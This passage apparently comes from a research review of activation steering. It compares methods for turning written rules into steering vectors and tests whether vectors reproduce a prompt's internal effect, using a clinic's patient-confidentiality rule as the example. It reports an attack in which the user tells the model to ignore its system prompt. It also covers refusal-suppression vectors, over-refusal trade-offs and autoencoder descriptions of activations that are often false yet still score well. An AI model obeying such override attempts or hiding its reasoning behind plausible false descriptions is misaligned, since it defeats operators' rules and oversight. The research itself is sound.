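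Chen and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about source text for persona vectors, which average activations over the answers. The two results may be compatible. A flattering reply stays flattering throughout, so most of its tokens come just before more flattery, and an average over them would include many useful activations. When Ye and colleagues removed the "about to act" direction from vectors made from prompts and answers together, success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

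The researchers' best source text combined an instruction, three worked examples and an answer that broke off just before the target, such as "During the week, I feel less stressed with my", where the target was dogs. The activation at "my" also reflects the question and the half-finished sentence, so they subtracted the activation produced by those two alone. With simple averaging, the success rate in the Gemma model was 86.3 per cent with this subtraction, 60.1 per cent when they subtracted contrasting examples instead, and 28.8 per cent with no subtraction. These figures overstate performance because they come from the best layer and strength for each vector, but the ranking of the main source texts held up when the researchers chose those settings on separate questions.

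For the medical rule, this suggests stopping the model at "Anna was away last week because", once with the rule in its prompt and once without, and taking the difference between the activations at that point. None of the four kinds of target had a condition, so it's a guess that this method would capture the rule rather than just a readiness to be discreet.

### Training a vector on examples of compliance

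Subtraction uses whatever difference exists between the activations. The alternative is to start with a vector of arbitrary numbers and adjust it until the steered model writes the replies you want. You can train the vector on example replies or train it to match the activations that the written prompt produces.

Reference-free Preference Steering, or RePS, uses example replies. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, took concepts and rules such as "include a telephone number in your response" and had GPT-4o-mini write replies that fit them. Each training example has a request, an ordinary reply y and a compliant reply y_c, and 72 such examples make one vector. For steering towards the concept, training tries to increase this quantity:

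Δ⁺ = (β⁺ / |y_c|) · log p(y_c) − (1 / |y|) · log p(y)

Here p is the probability that the steered model gives a reply, and |y| is the reply's length in tokens, included so that long replies aren't penalized for their length. The weight β⁺ is the larger of 1 and the gap between the two replies' log probabilities in the unsteered model, so the compliant reply counts more when it was less likely before steering.

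The loss for this half is −log σ(Δ⁺), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose β⁺ is 1, and the steered model's average log probability per token is −2 for the compliant reply and −1 for the ordinary reply. Then Δ⁺ is −1 and the loss is 1.31. If training moves the averages to −1 and −3, Δ⁺ rises to 2 and the loss falls to 0.13.

The other half of the objective swaps the replies. It removes the vector's direction from the activation and rewards the model for preferring the *ordinary* reply:

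h′ = h − (max(0, h·w) / ‖w‖²) · w

If w is the vector (3, −1, 0) from the earlier worked example, its dot product with the activation (2, 2, 4) is 4 and its squared length is 10. The method therefore subtracts 0.4w from the activation to get (0.8, 2.4, 4), whose dot product with w is zero. Training minimises the sum of both losses, so the same vector must produce the behaviour when added and prevent it when removed.

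An earlier method, BiPO, also learned from preferred and rejected replies, but it measured them against the unsteered model, which pulled the vector back towards normal behaviour. Wu and colleagues argue that this works against steering, because a steered reply is often one the unsteered model would hardly ever write, such as programming advice that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Their results on AxBench support this. In that benchmark, a judge model rates each reply from 0 to 2 on including the concept, answering the request and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. On one set of concepts for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a RePS vector scored 0.756, a vector trained only to make the compliant replies likely scored 0.663, and BiPO scored 0.199. Prompting scored 0.698, below RePS, but remained well ahead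 in the largest models.

In the test closest to the clinic's problem, Wu and colleagues used 20 rules that a program could check. They trained vectors for the behaviours and applied them with a negative strength to suppress those behaviours, while the user told the model to ignore its system prompt. In a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the vector scored 0.734 for suppression. A written prohibition scored 0.275 when it came before the user's message and 0.135 when it came after. Larger models were easier to turn against a written rule because they follow instructions better, including the attacker's. Someone trying to get Anna's diagnosis out of a chatbot may get it to ignore a rule in its prompt, but can't cancel a vector just by telling the chatbot to ignore it. On a different set of ordinary concepts, with no attack, prompting suppressed better than the vectors did.

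GPT-4o-mini writes replies based on the rule, and a RePS vector is trained on those replies rather than on the rule's wording. This can be an advantage, since a clinic could have its lawyers check the examples, but the examples must also cover the rule's exception. The compliant replies in the published training sets always contain the concept, so a vector can't learn from them when to leave it out. For the medical rule, the set would need conversations in which the patient has consented and the preferred reply discloses the record. Even then, a single vector might not be able to fit both kinds of conversation.

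### Picking a feature by its label

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active parts, called features, each with its own direction. Researchers have trained large sets of these autoencoders for open models, and language models have labelled the features based on the texts that activate them. A developer can search the labels for something like "patient confidentiality" and add that feature's direction to the model's activations, without further data or training.

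The label describes what a feature responds to, but steering depends on what the feature does when someone adds it. The two can differ, as they did with Stolfo and colleagues' vectors for forbidden words. A feature that is active on text about patient confidentiality may well make the model discuss confidentiality, which would not protect Anna.

The concepts in AxBench are themselves feature labels, so every concept has a feature that supposedly matches it, which makes the test about as favourable as possible. Even so, Wu and colleagues report scores for this method of 0.151 in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.191 in the 9-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. In the results collected in *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025), a variant that picked whichever feature best detected the concept in labelled text scored slightly lower still, so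 being good at detecting a concept evidently did not make a feature good for steering.

The autoencoder may also have no feature that matches the rule. Its features are set before anyone searches them, and it tends to learn things that come up often in its training text, so a rule with a condition and an exception is unlikely to match one. A developer might combine features for health, disclosure and permission, but this would have the same problem as the three privacy vectors, whose sum was one more fixed vector.

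### Networks that read the description

All the methods so far require either new work for each instruction or an existing direction that happens to match it. Developers can instead train a text-to-vector network on thousands of descriptions. Once trained, the network produces a vector for a new description in a single pass.

HyperSteer is a copy of the model it steers, with some later layers removed. It takes a description such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and a small network at the end turns the activation at the description's last token into a steering vector. During training, Sun and colleagues added that vector to the frozen original model and adjusted the copy so that the original became more likely to produce a suitable example reply. They used about 16,000 descriptions, each with 72 requests.

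The method has three versions. The first takes only the description as input, so its vector for a given description is the same in every conversation. The second also takes the user's request. The third uses the steered model's activations on the request, through a mechanism called cross-attention that lets one network use information from another. The AxBench scores below are for 500 descriptions that were not used to train any of the versions.

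| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.373 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and request | 0.480 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, description and activations | 0.608 | 0.934 |

On the smaller model, the strongest version scored 0.608 for descriptions it had never seen, beating the 0.509 of the best earlier steering method, which trained a separate vector for each concept. The strongest version's scores also rose steadily with more training descriptions, though each further gain required multiplying the amount of training data.

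But the version that turns a sentence into a single vector scored only about half as high as prompting on the smaller model. The gap between the versions suggests that the best vector for an instruction depends on the conversation, even when the instruction only names a topic. For a rule whose exception depends on the patient's file, the best vector would probably vary far more with the conversation.

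Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, go further and drop the fixed push altogether. Their method, FLAS, moves the activation in several small steps. At each one, a trained network looks at where the activation is now and at the description c, and gives a direction and speed for the next step:

h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, kT/N, c)

N is the number of steps, usually three, and T acts as the strength. If the output of v were the same for every activation, the steps would add up to ordinary steering with α = T. In practice the output varies, so the path bends, and the total pushes on two different tokens have an average cosine similarity of only 0.29. Cutting the path to a single step lowered the score on the smaller Gemma model from 1.015 to 0.837.

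FLAS's score of 1.015 is for unseen descriptions, compared with 0.762 for prompting. On the 9-billion-parameter model, FLAS scores 1.113 and prompting scores 1.091. Jin and colleagues describe FLAS as the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. However, AxBench's list of unseen concepts isn't public, so they drew 100 of their own and took the prompting scores from the earlier papers, which used other concepts. The 0.25 lead should hold up despite this mismatch, but the 0.02 lead on the 9-billion-parameter model means very little.

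It's also unclear whether FLAS turns the description into a direction at all. The description remains an input that the steering network uses at every step and every token, which is closer to prompting the model by another route. Unlike a fixed vector, this method can respond to the conversation, but it gives up most of what made a direction attractive, since nobody can take a cosine with it or inspect it apart from the text. FLAS also encodes the description with only the first two layers of the base model. That worked well enough for topics, but two layers may not be enough to work out what "unless that person has consented" applies to. The steering network could do some of that work.

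In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a technique from image generation to train a network that turns random noise into activations that fit a description. They take a real activation a₁ and a random point a₀, choose a point on the straight line between them, and train the network to predict the direction of travel, a₁ − a₀, from that point and the description. To edit an activation, they run the process partway backwards under a description of the current text, which moves the activation towards noise, and then forwards under a description of the desired text. Going further back makes the edit stronger.

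A description, like a rule, can hold several requirements at once. Shi and colleagues wrote all of an example's constraints into one string and trained on the whole, so in principle the network could learn how the parts fit together. The results show little sign that it did. On prompts with ten constraints, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model satisfied 10.4 per cent without steering and 13.1 per cent with it, even though the prompts already stated the constraints. On prompts with five, it satisfied 21.5 per cent either way. The same method raised the model's average score for traits such as sycophancy from 5 to 82 out of 100. Single traits are evidently much easier to convey than a list of demands, which is closer to what a rule contains.

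UniSteer can also classify an activation, and this by-product may be more useful to a clinic than its main function. It blurs the activation, rebuilds it under several candidate descriptions, and chooses the description that gives the closest match. In the Qwen model, it correctly distinguished toxic from non-toxic text 85 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for the best of the other methods. This provides a detector that someone can specify in words, which a gated vector needs for its condition. Nobody has tried it on anything as subtle as whether the right person has consented.

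### Translating activations into words and back

The networks above learn from examples of the desired behaviour. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders learn from the activations alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model together. The verbalizer takes an activation, in place of one of its input tokens, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. The loss is the squared distance between the two:

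L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here z is the verbalizer's text and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, and its reward is higher when the reconstruction is more accurate.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstructor's loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives a loss of 1 and the reconstructor's loss is 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbalizer produced gibberish without initial training, so the researchers first trained it and the reconstructor on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This step alone gave 0.3 to 0.4.

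For steering, the reconstructor is the interesting half, because it maps text to activations. The method is to edit a description and take the difference:

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

Subtracting also cancels some of the reconstructor's errors, because both descriptions share most of their words. The researchers then scale Δ to a chosen fraction of the original activation's length and add it to that activation.

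Researchers tried this on a couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's text at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text, then steered the model only at the line-break token. At a high enough strength the rhyme changed, most often to "mouse" or "house", but this worked only about half the time. Some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

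The edit may have merely made the word "mouse" more likely, but that kind of explanation fits a second experiment less well. The system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers edited the description to mention a penalty instead of a reward, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random vector. The edit changed a fact about the situation without specifying which number to give, and the model adjusted its answer accordingly.

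The medical rule needs something similar. A developer could take a description of a conversation about Anna's records, change "has not consented" to "has consented", and get a direction for the exception alone. The developer could then use it to test whether the model's behavior depends on consent. The direction wouldn't be the whole rule, which also needs something that makes consent matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present their edits as evidence about the descriptions and don't claim that the edits steer models better than other methods do.

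A serious objection to relying on the descriptions is that they can be false. Training rewards the pair for recovering the activation, and a false description works if the reconstructor has learned to decode it. Anthropic's researchers looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the meaning of the words carries most of the information. But the researchers also found that the descriptions contained many false claims about the text, usually right about the theme but wrong about the details. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though only on average.

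In a 2026 robustness test, researchers trained autoencoders for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and altered the summaries used to start training. When every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, training removed it within 100 rounds. When the summaries were deliberately false, only 0.7 per cent of the autoencoder's claims about the text were true, yet it still explained 68 per cent of the variance, compared with 70 per cent for one that started from unaltered summaries. Even with unaltered summaries, training reduced the share of true claims from 21 per cent to 7.6 per cent.

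A good reconstruction score is therefore no evidence that a description is true. False summaries may have scored well because they usually quoted the last words of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which covers those words, reached 67 per cent. The Qwen model is also small, and Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is more accurate. About 64 per cent of its claims about themes are true, as are about a quarter of its claims about details. But Anna's consent would be a detail. If the verbalizer's statement that she has consented is right a quarter of the time, editing it is not a sound basis for a privacy rule, unless tests of the model's behaviour show that the edit had the effect its wording implies.

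The test didn't include steering, so nobody knows whether edits to false descriptions still produce usable directions. Two autoencoders with equal scores could respond quite differently to the same edit.

| Method | What the text does | What else it takes | Where meaning can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without the instruction | Goes into the prompt | Ordinary requests to average over | Specific words, numbers and "not" |
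| Persona vectors | Briefs a model that writes the contrast | Generated prompts and answers, a judge | That model's reading of the description |
| RePS | Briefs a model that writes replies | 72 examples and training for each vector | Anything the replies don't illustrate |
| Feature label | Serves as a search term | An existing sparse autoencoder | Between what activates a feature and what it does |
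| HyperSteer | Is the input to a network | About 16,000 training descriptions | Whatever depends on the conversation, in the version with one vector per text |
| FLAS | Guides every step of the edit | About 16,000 training descriptions | Shallow reading of the text; training on topics, not rules |
| UniSteer | Describes the present and desired states | About 270,000 source examples | Lists of several requirements |
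| Natural language autoencoder | Gets edited, then turned back into activations | Two copies of the model, trained together | False descriptions that still reconstruct well |

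## Whether a steering vector reproduces what the instruction does inside the model

A steering vector can be faithful to a written instruction in three senses. "Same outputs" means the steered model writes the replies it would write with the instruction in its prompt. "Same states" means its activations also match. "Same computation" means the model then uses the vector's change to its activations as it would use the instruction, combining it with the facts of each conversation. Researchers mostly judge steering vectors by their outputs.

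A steering vector can produce the same outputs as a written instruction in testing without having the same effect inside the model. Suppose a clinic's rule is that its chatbot may discuss patients only with their consent. If no patient in the test conversations has consented, a chatbot that never discusses patients does as well as one that follows the rule. Their outputs differ only once a patient consents. The clinic cares about outputs, but it can test only a sample of the conversations its chatbot will have. Evidence about the model's internal states and computation can help predict how the chatbot will behave in the rest.

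### Prompts and vectors as changes in belief

A short formula predicts how prompts and vectors combine to change a model's outputs. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model's behaviour as if it depended on a degree of belief in a concept, such as a narcissistic personality. Examples in the prompt count as evidence for the concept. A steering vector changes the starting belief, before any evidence. Measured in log-odds, where 0 means a probability of one half, the two effects add:

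log-odds = b + aα + γNˢ

Here b is the starting belief, α is the strength of the vector, and a is how much each unit of strength matters. N is the number of examples in the prompt, γ is their weight, and s is a power below 1, so each further example counts for less. With b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and s = 0.5, the probability of the target behaviour comes out like this:

| Examples in the prompt | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
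|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Without steering, it takes 16 examples to reach 50 per cent. At a strength of 1, it takes four.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with five personas. Each prompt gave the model up to 128 example questions with answers that fitted the persona, then asked whether it would say a particular statement. They estimated the four constants from the results at some steering strengths and used the formula to predict the probabilities of the model's answers at others. The predicted and real probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

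This is good but narrow evidence that prompts and vectors can substitute for each other. The formula describes average answers to yes-or-no questions at moderate steering strengths, and the prompts contained examples rather than written instructions. In at least one other model, Phi-4 mini, steering had no clear effect.

The formula also implies that, for the medical rule, a vector adds the same aα to the log-odds of withholding a record whether or not the patient has consented. As in the earlier example with starting numbers of 1 and 5, the vector can get both cases right only if the model is already more likely to share the record when the patient has consented.

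### Copying a prompt token by token

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compare the activations themselves. They have a model write a reply with an instruction in its prompt, then run it over the same reply without the instruction. The difference at token i is the push that the instruction supplied there:

Δᵢ = hᵢ (with the instruction) − hᵢ (without it)

In this view, prompting is steering with a separate vector for each token. One constant vector could reproduce it only if all these vectors had the same direction and length, but their lengths vary widely. When the instruction was to be sycophantic, the vector was long at sentence breaks and at points where the reply could become more or less flattering, and close to zero at some other tokens.

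Heyman and Vandeputte therefore keep a single direction z but let its strength depend on the current activation:

h′ = h + α · max(0, h·w + b) · z

The method adds nothing at a token where h·w + b is −2, and adds 3αz at a token where it is 3. This is called a Prompt Steering Replacement, or PSR. Training uses replies in which the written instruction worked, and adjusts w, b and z to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones, at the steered layer and in later layers. Another version has a separate w, b and z for every layer.

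They tested it on three of Chen and colleagues' persona traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The scores below, out of 100, show how strongly the replies expressed each trait when steering left them as coherent as prompting did.

| Method | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
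| Constant vector trained to match prompted activations, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained the same way, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength from token to token helped every model when steering was applied at a single layer. Steering at every layer helped much more, and in that setting constant vectors did about as well as varying ones. The training target and the number of layers therefore seem to account for more of the gain than the token-by-token variation that motivated the method. PSR at every layer also beat prompting on AxBench, by 0.871 to 0.731 in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, though the steered replies were less relevant to the request.

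Heyman and Vandeputte measure how closely the states match by taking the distance between the shift from steering and the shift from the prompt, then dividing it by the length of the prompt's shift. If the prompt shifts an activation by (3, 4) and steering shifts it by (0, 4), the error is 3/5, or 0.6. Without steering, the error is 1.

For sycophancy in the 3-billion-parameter Llama, single-layer methods had errors above 1 at the layer where they added the vector, meaning that the steered activations there were further from the prompted ones than unsteered activations were. The error fell below 1 in later layers, so those layers apparently undid part of the mismatch. PSR applied at every layer did far better. From layer 10 onwards, its activations were closer to the prompted ones than activations from different wordings of the same instruction were to each other.

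That last comparison sets a reasonable standard for "same states". Rewording a clinic's rule as "Keep patients' details private unless they agree" would also change the activations, but nobody would conclude that the clinic had a new rule.

The match was much worse for format instructions, such as answering in JSON or in a given number of sections. For several kinds of instruction, training barely reduced the distance to the prompted activations, which suggests that one direction per layer can't reproduce what these prompts do. Heyman and Vandeputte got better results when they trained PSR only to make the right replies likely, without matching the activations. Steered at one layer, Phi-3 mini followed 62.8 per cent of the instructions with this version and 29.3 per cent with the version trained to copy activations. With prompting, it followed 72.5 per cent.

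A steering strength that varies by token would suit the medical rule. But like CAST's gate, PSR could apply the exception only if the current activation already showed whether Anna had consented.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect steering to have trouble reproducing longer instructions. A prompt affects later tokens through attention heads, each of which takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. *One Token Can Be Enough* proves that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token's activation can give a head exactly the output that one extra prompt token would have produced. For example, suppose a head gives the last ordinary token a weight of 1 and a value of 2, an extra prompt token a weight of 3 and a value of 6, and everything else a total weight of 2 and a value of 0. Its output is (1×2 + 3×6)/6, or about 3.3. Without the extra token, the head gives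 the same output if steering changes the last ordinary token's weight to 4 and its value to 5.

This works only for one particular token attending to the prompt. Another token might give the two original tokens weights of 3 and 1, which would require a combined value of 3 instead of 5. Each additional prompt token can add constraints, and the medical rule has more than a dozen tokens. In tests on real models, matches generally became less accurate as prompts got longer. The proof also covers only a single layer, so it doesn't establish that one vector can reproduce a prompt's effect throughout a model.

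### Steered states that no prompt produces

Steering almost never puts a model in exactly the same state as an instruction does. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost surely matches none that a prompt could produce. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so only finitely many prompts are possible, and they can produce only finitely many activations at a given layer. Steering moves an activation away from one of these points, and the chance of landing exactly on another is zero, just as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly 0.5.

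In practice, steering vectors are computed from the model's own activations rather than chosen at random. Mishra and colleagues show that the result still holds for difference-of-means vectors if each average covers at least two prompts. Someone could design a vector to match another prompt's activation at one token, but the match would almost surely fail at the next token, where the probability is over the model's random initial weights.

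They also looked for matching prompts in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. An algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary, one position at a time, recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token. The nearest tokens usually made up the original prompt, and running that prompt produced unsteered replies.

In another experiment relevant to the belief-updating formula, Mishra and colleagues compared a vector that suppresses refusals with prompts containing up to 64 examples of an assistant that doesn't refuse. With 32 or more examples, the 1-billion-parameter Llama often stopped refusing, as it did under steering. But its activations were further from the steered ones than they were with no examples. Mishra and colleagues accept the formula as a useful abstraction but reject it as an account of the mechanism.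 That seems right, since the formula's tests only measured outputs.

The theorem rules out only exact matches between steered and prompted activations, so steered behaviour could still be the same as prompted behaviour. A steered activation could be a billionth of a unit from a prompted one and lead to the same reply. The proof builds on an earlier result that two different prompts almost surely never produce identical activations, so even two wordings of the medical rule would not match exactly. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Their proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Steered activations still had no match when the researchers tried a heavily rounded model.

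The theorem does give a clinic reason to be careful about what it concludes from tests. Steering can put a model into states that ordinary text never produces, so good results with a rule in the prompt don't guarantee good results with a vector made from that rule. A vector's success also doesn't show that any wording would have the same effect.

### Whether the model uses the change in the same way

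Researchers often build steering vectors from examples of the desired behaviour, so it matters whether a model processes an instruction and a set of examples in the same way. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, studied this with about 50 simple tasks. For one task, the prompt might contain the instruction "Map a country to its capital city" or pairs such as Japan and Tokyo.

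The researchers used function vectors, which are built from the outputs of individual attention heads. They averaged each head's output over prompts that conveyed the task, inserted that average into runs on uninformative prompts, and measured how much it raised the probability of the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the averages from the 20 heads that raised this probability most. In the best models, vectors made from instructions raised accuracy on questions with no instruction from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent.

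The top 20 attention heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples were mostly different. They had seven heads in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. Even four is more than expected by chance, because the larger models have 1,024 heads and two random sets of 20 would usually share none.

Davidson and colleagues then mixed instructions and examples, using one kind of prompt to choose the heads and the other to record their outputs. All the mixtures did worse than vectors that used the same kind of prompt for both steps. Of the two types of mixture, choosing heads with instructions and recording their outputs with examples usually worked better. The heads that matter for instructions seem to play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

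A vector trained on replies that follow the medical rule may therefore use different parts of the model than the written rule does. The evidence is limited, because the tasks were mostly one-step word puzzles and failing to find a common representation doesn't prove that none exists. Adding both function vectors worked better than adding one, which might mean that they carry different information, but in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both.

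Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested more directly whether editing an activation changes a model's computation. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state included a bit (0 or 1) that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the activation at the token where the model had written it, without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the flipped bit in 80 and 91 per cent of cases, compared with about 2 per cent for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed accordingly, so the edit had given the model a different bit to compute from rather than a fixed answer.

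Function vectors worked differently. In the first version of the task, one of them produced the desired next state in 64 per cent of new cases, not far behind the direct edit, but at most 13 per cent of its squared length lay in the part of the activation space that held the bit.

The researchers then tried two ordinary tasks, changing verbs to the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. They compared prompts whose examples had correct answers with prompts whose examples had scrambled ones. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations from the two kinds of prompt. When scaled down to that typical length, they did almost nothing. Even copying in the real activation from the correct prompt at one layer had less than 2 per cent of the effect of doing so at that layer and every later one.

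Successful steering didn't recreate the natural state in either task, so we can't assume it does in others. Shih and colleagues chose these two tasks because steering worked well in them, so the results don't show how common the mismatch is.

Their test applies well to the medical rule. If an edit changes what the model represents as true about Anna's consent, later steps should use the new fact appropriately. The chatbot should share her record with the brother she named, keep Ben's record private, and stop sharing Anna's record if she withdraws her consent two messages later. A vector that only makes disclosure more likely could pass the first check and fail the other two.

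### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that even if a vector passes every behavioural test a clinic can think of, this doesn't show that the vector represents the rule, because many other vectors would pass the same tests.

For small changes, the effect of a vector v on the model's output scores is roughly αJv, where J is a table of how much each score responds to each number in the activation. If some other vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then:

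J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

For a single output score that depends equally on the first two numbers of an activation and not on the third, J = (1, 1, 0). The vector v = (3, −1, 0) from the earlier examples raises this score by 2, and the vector v₀ = (−4, 4, 0) doesn't change it. Their sum, (−1, 3, 0), also raises the score by 2, although its cosine similarity with v is −0.6. Adding any multiple of v₀ to v gives the same increase, so we can't tell from behaviour which of these vectors is the real one.

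Venkatesh and Kurapath compared two kinds of steering vector in two models, using five traits such as formality and politeness. For each trait, they made one vector by difference of means and another from the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Yet when automatic classifiers scored the steered replies for the trait, the average scores for the two vectors always differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

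The experiments are weaker than the argument. The sign of the direction of greatest variation is arbitrary, so the calculation could equally have returned the opposite direction. If the vectors had strong effects, some of the ten pairs should have pushed the trait in opposite directions, unless the researchers chose the signs to prevent it. None clearly did, which may mean that some of the vectors barely changed the classifier scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath also tried adding random directions at right angles to v, and the classifier scores again differed little. But when the added direction was as long as v, it changed the raw output scores 54 to 105 per cent as much as steering with v had, so the outputs differed in ways the classifiers did not detect.

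The mathematics also doesn't establish the claim about behaviour in general, because J depends on the conversation, so a v₀ that has no effect in one conversation may have an effect in another. For example, two vectors could produce identical behaviour in every test about patients who haven't consented, but different behaviour when a patient has.

Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the problem as "representational, not functional". A developer who only wants a more formal chatbot can use whichever vector works. In support of this view, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found in *What Drives Representation Steering?* that refusal vectors made in different ways act through largely the same connections inside a model, even though their cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42.

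This reply is good where the target is a general tendency and the tests resemble later use. It is weaker for the medical rule, because the important cases are rare and the clinic can't test them all. Knowing that a vector represented the rule, including its exception, would give some reason to trust it in an untested case, and more reason than knowing only that it passed the tests.

### Scaling the instruction's own effect

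Some researchers have tried to keep the written instruction and adjust how strongly it acts. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, start from the activation at the last token of a user's request, with and without a safety instruction in the prompt. They define a matrix, the safety operator, that turns the activation without the instruction into the activation with it. The matrix stretches the activation space along a single direction, by this factor:

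λ = (h_with · h_without) / ‖h_without‖²

If the activation is (2, 2, 4) without the instruction and (3, 2, 5) with it, λ is 30/24, or 1.25. λ doesn't measure change at right angles to the original activation. If the instruction produced (4, 0, 4) instead, λ would be exactly 1 even though the activation had changed. Dherin and colleagues therefore aren't always right to read a value close to 1 as a weak effect. In their experiments, the two activations stayed closely aligned, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

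They then adjusted the instruction to minimise:

loss = −(average of λ² on harmful requests) + ρ × (average of (1 − λ²)² on harmless requests)

This strengthens the instruction where it should apply and weakens it elsewhere, and ρ sets the balance between the two. The changes were to the instruction's tokens or to extra tokens after it, and did not involve a steering vector.

The starting instruction told a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to be helpful, honest and harmless. It cut the model's compliance with harmful requests from 26.5 to 13.8 per cent but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 11.6 to 19.6 per cent. Low values of ρ cut compliance with harmful requests below 2 per cent but pushed refusals of harmless ones above 50 per cent, while high values brought the model back towards its starting point. At an intermediate value, the best version reduced both errors by about 4 percentage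 points on new requests. That version replaced the instruction with optimised numbers that did not correspond to readable words. Adding an ungrammatical suffix of real words reduced compliance with harmful requests by 3 percentage points and left refusals of harmless ones about the same.

This gives a written instruction something like the adjustable strength that makes vectors attractive. It also avoids a weakness of fixed vectors, because the model recomputes the instruction's effect for each request. A clinic could try the same training, replacing the harmful requests with conversations in which the patient hasn't consented and the harmless ones with conversations in which the patient has. That distinction is finer than any Dherin and colleagues tested. They used two general safety instructions and one family of models, and the improvements didn't carry over evenly to other sets of requests.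 The instruction also has to stay in the prompt, so the method can't replace a written rule with a direction.

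## Whether the direction carries the named rule or a broader category

Researchers usually name a vector after the instruction or examples they made it from, but the vector may act through something much broader that the instruction involves. For example, a vector made from the medical rule could keep Anna's diagnosis private by making the clinic's chatbot secretive about everything, and it would still do well in any test that only counts leaked diagnoses.

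Specificity is how far an intervention moves its named target without moving close alternatives. Goyal and Daumé (2026) divide it into three parts in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. Their example is a vector that stops a model from refusing harmless questions, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. General specificity means the model still writes fluently and does well on unrelated tests. Control specificity means it still refuses harmful requests. Robust specificity means it keeps refusing them when someone tries to trick it. Of the 12 steering methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight included a check of general abilities, two included a check of closely related behaviour, and none checked that behaviour under attack.

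Some targets are easier to isolate than others. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) studies models that send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The researchers favoured the experts linked to one concept at a time and measured the effect on words for all nine concepts. For the two concepts that responded most strongly, this mainly raised their own words, while for weaker ones it also raised the words of other concepts. Results can also depend on the measure. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compares pairs such as Paris and Tokyo, and an apparent trend with model size disappeared when the researchers measured specificity.

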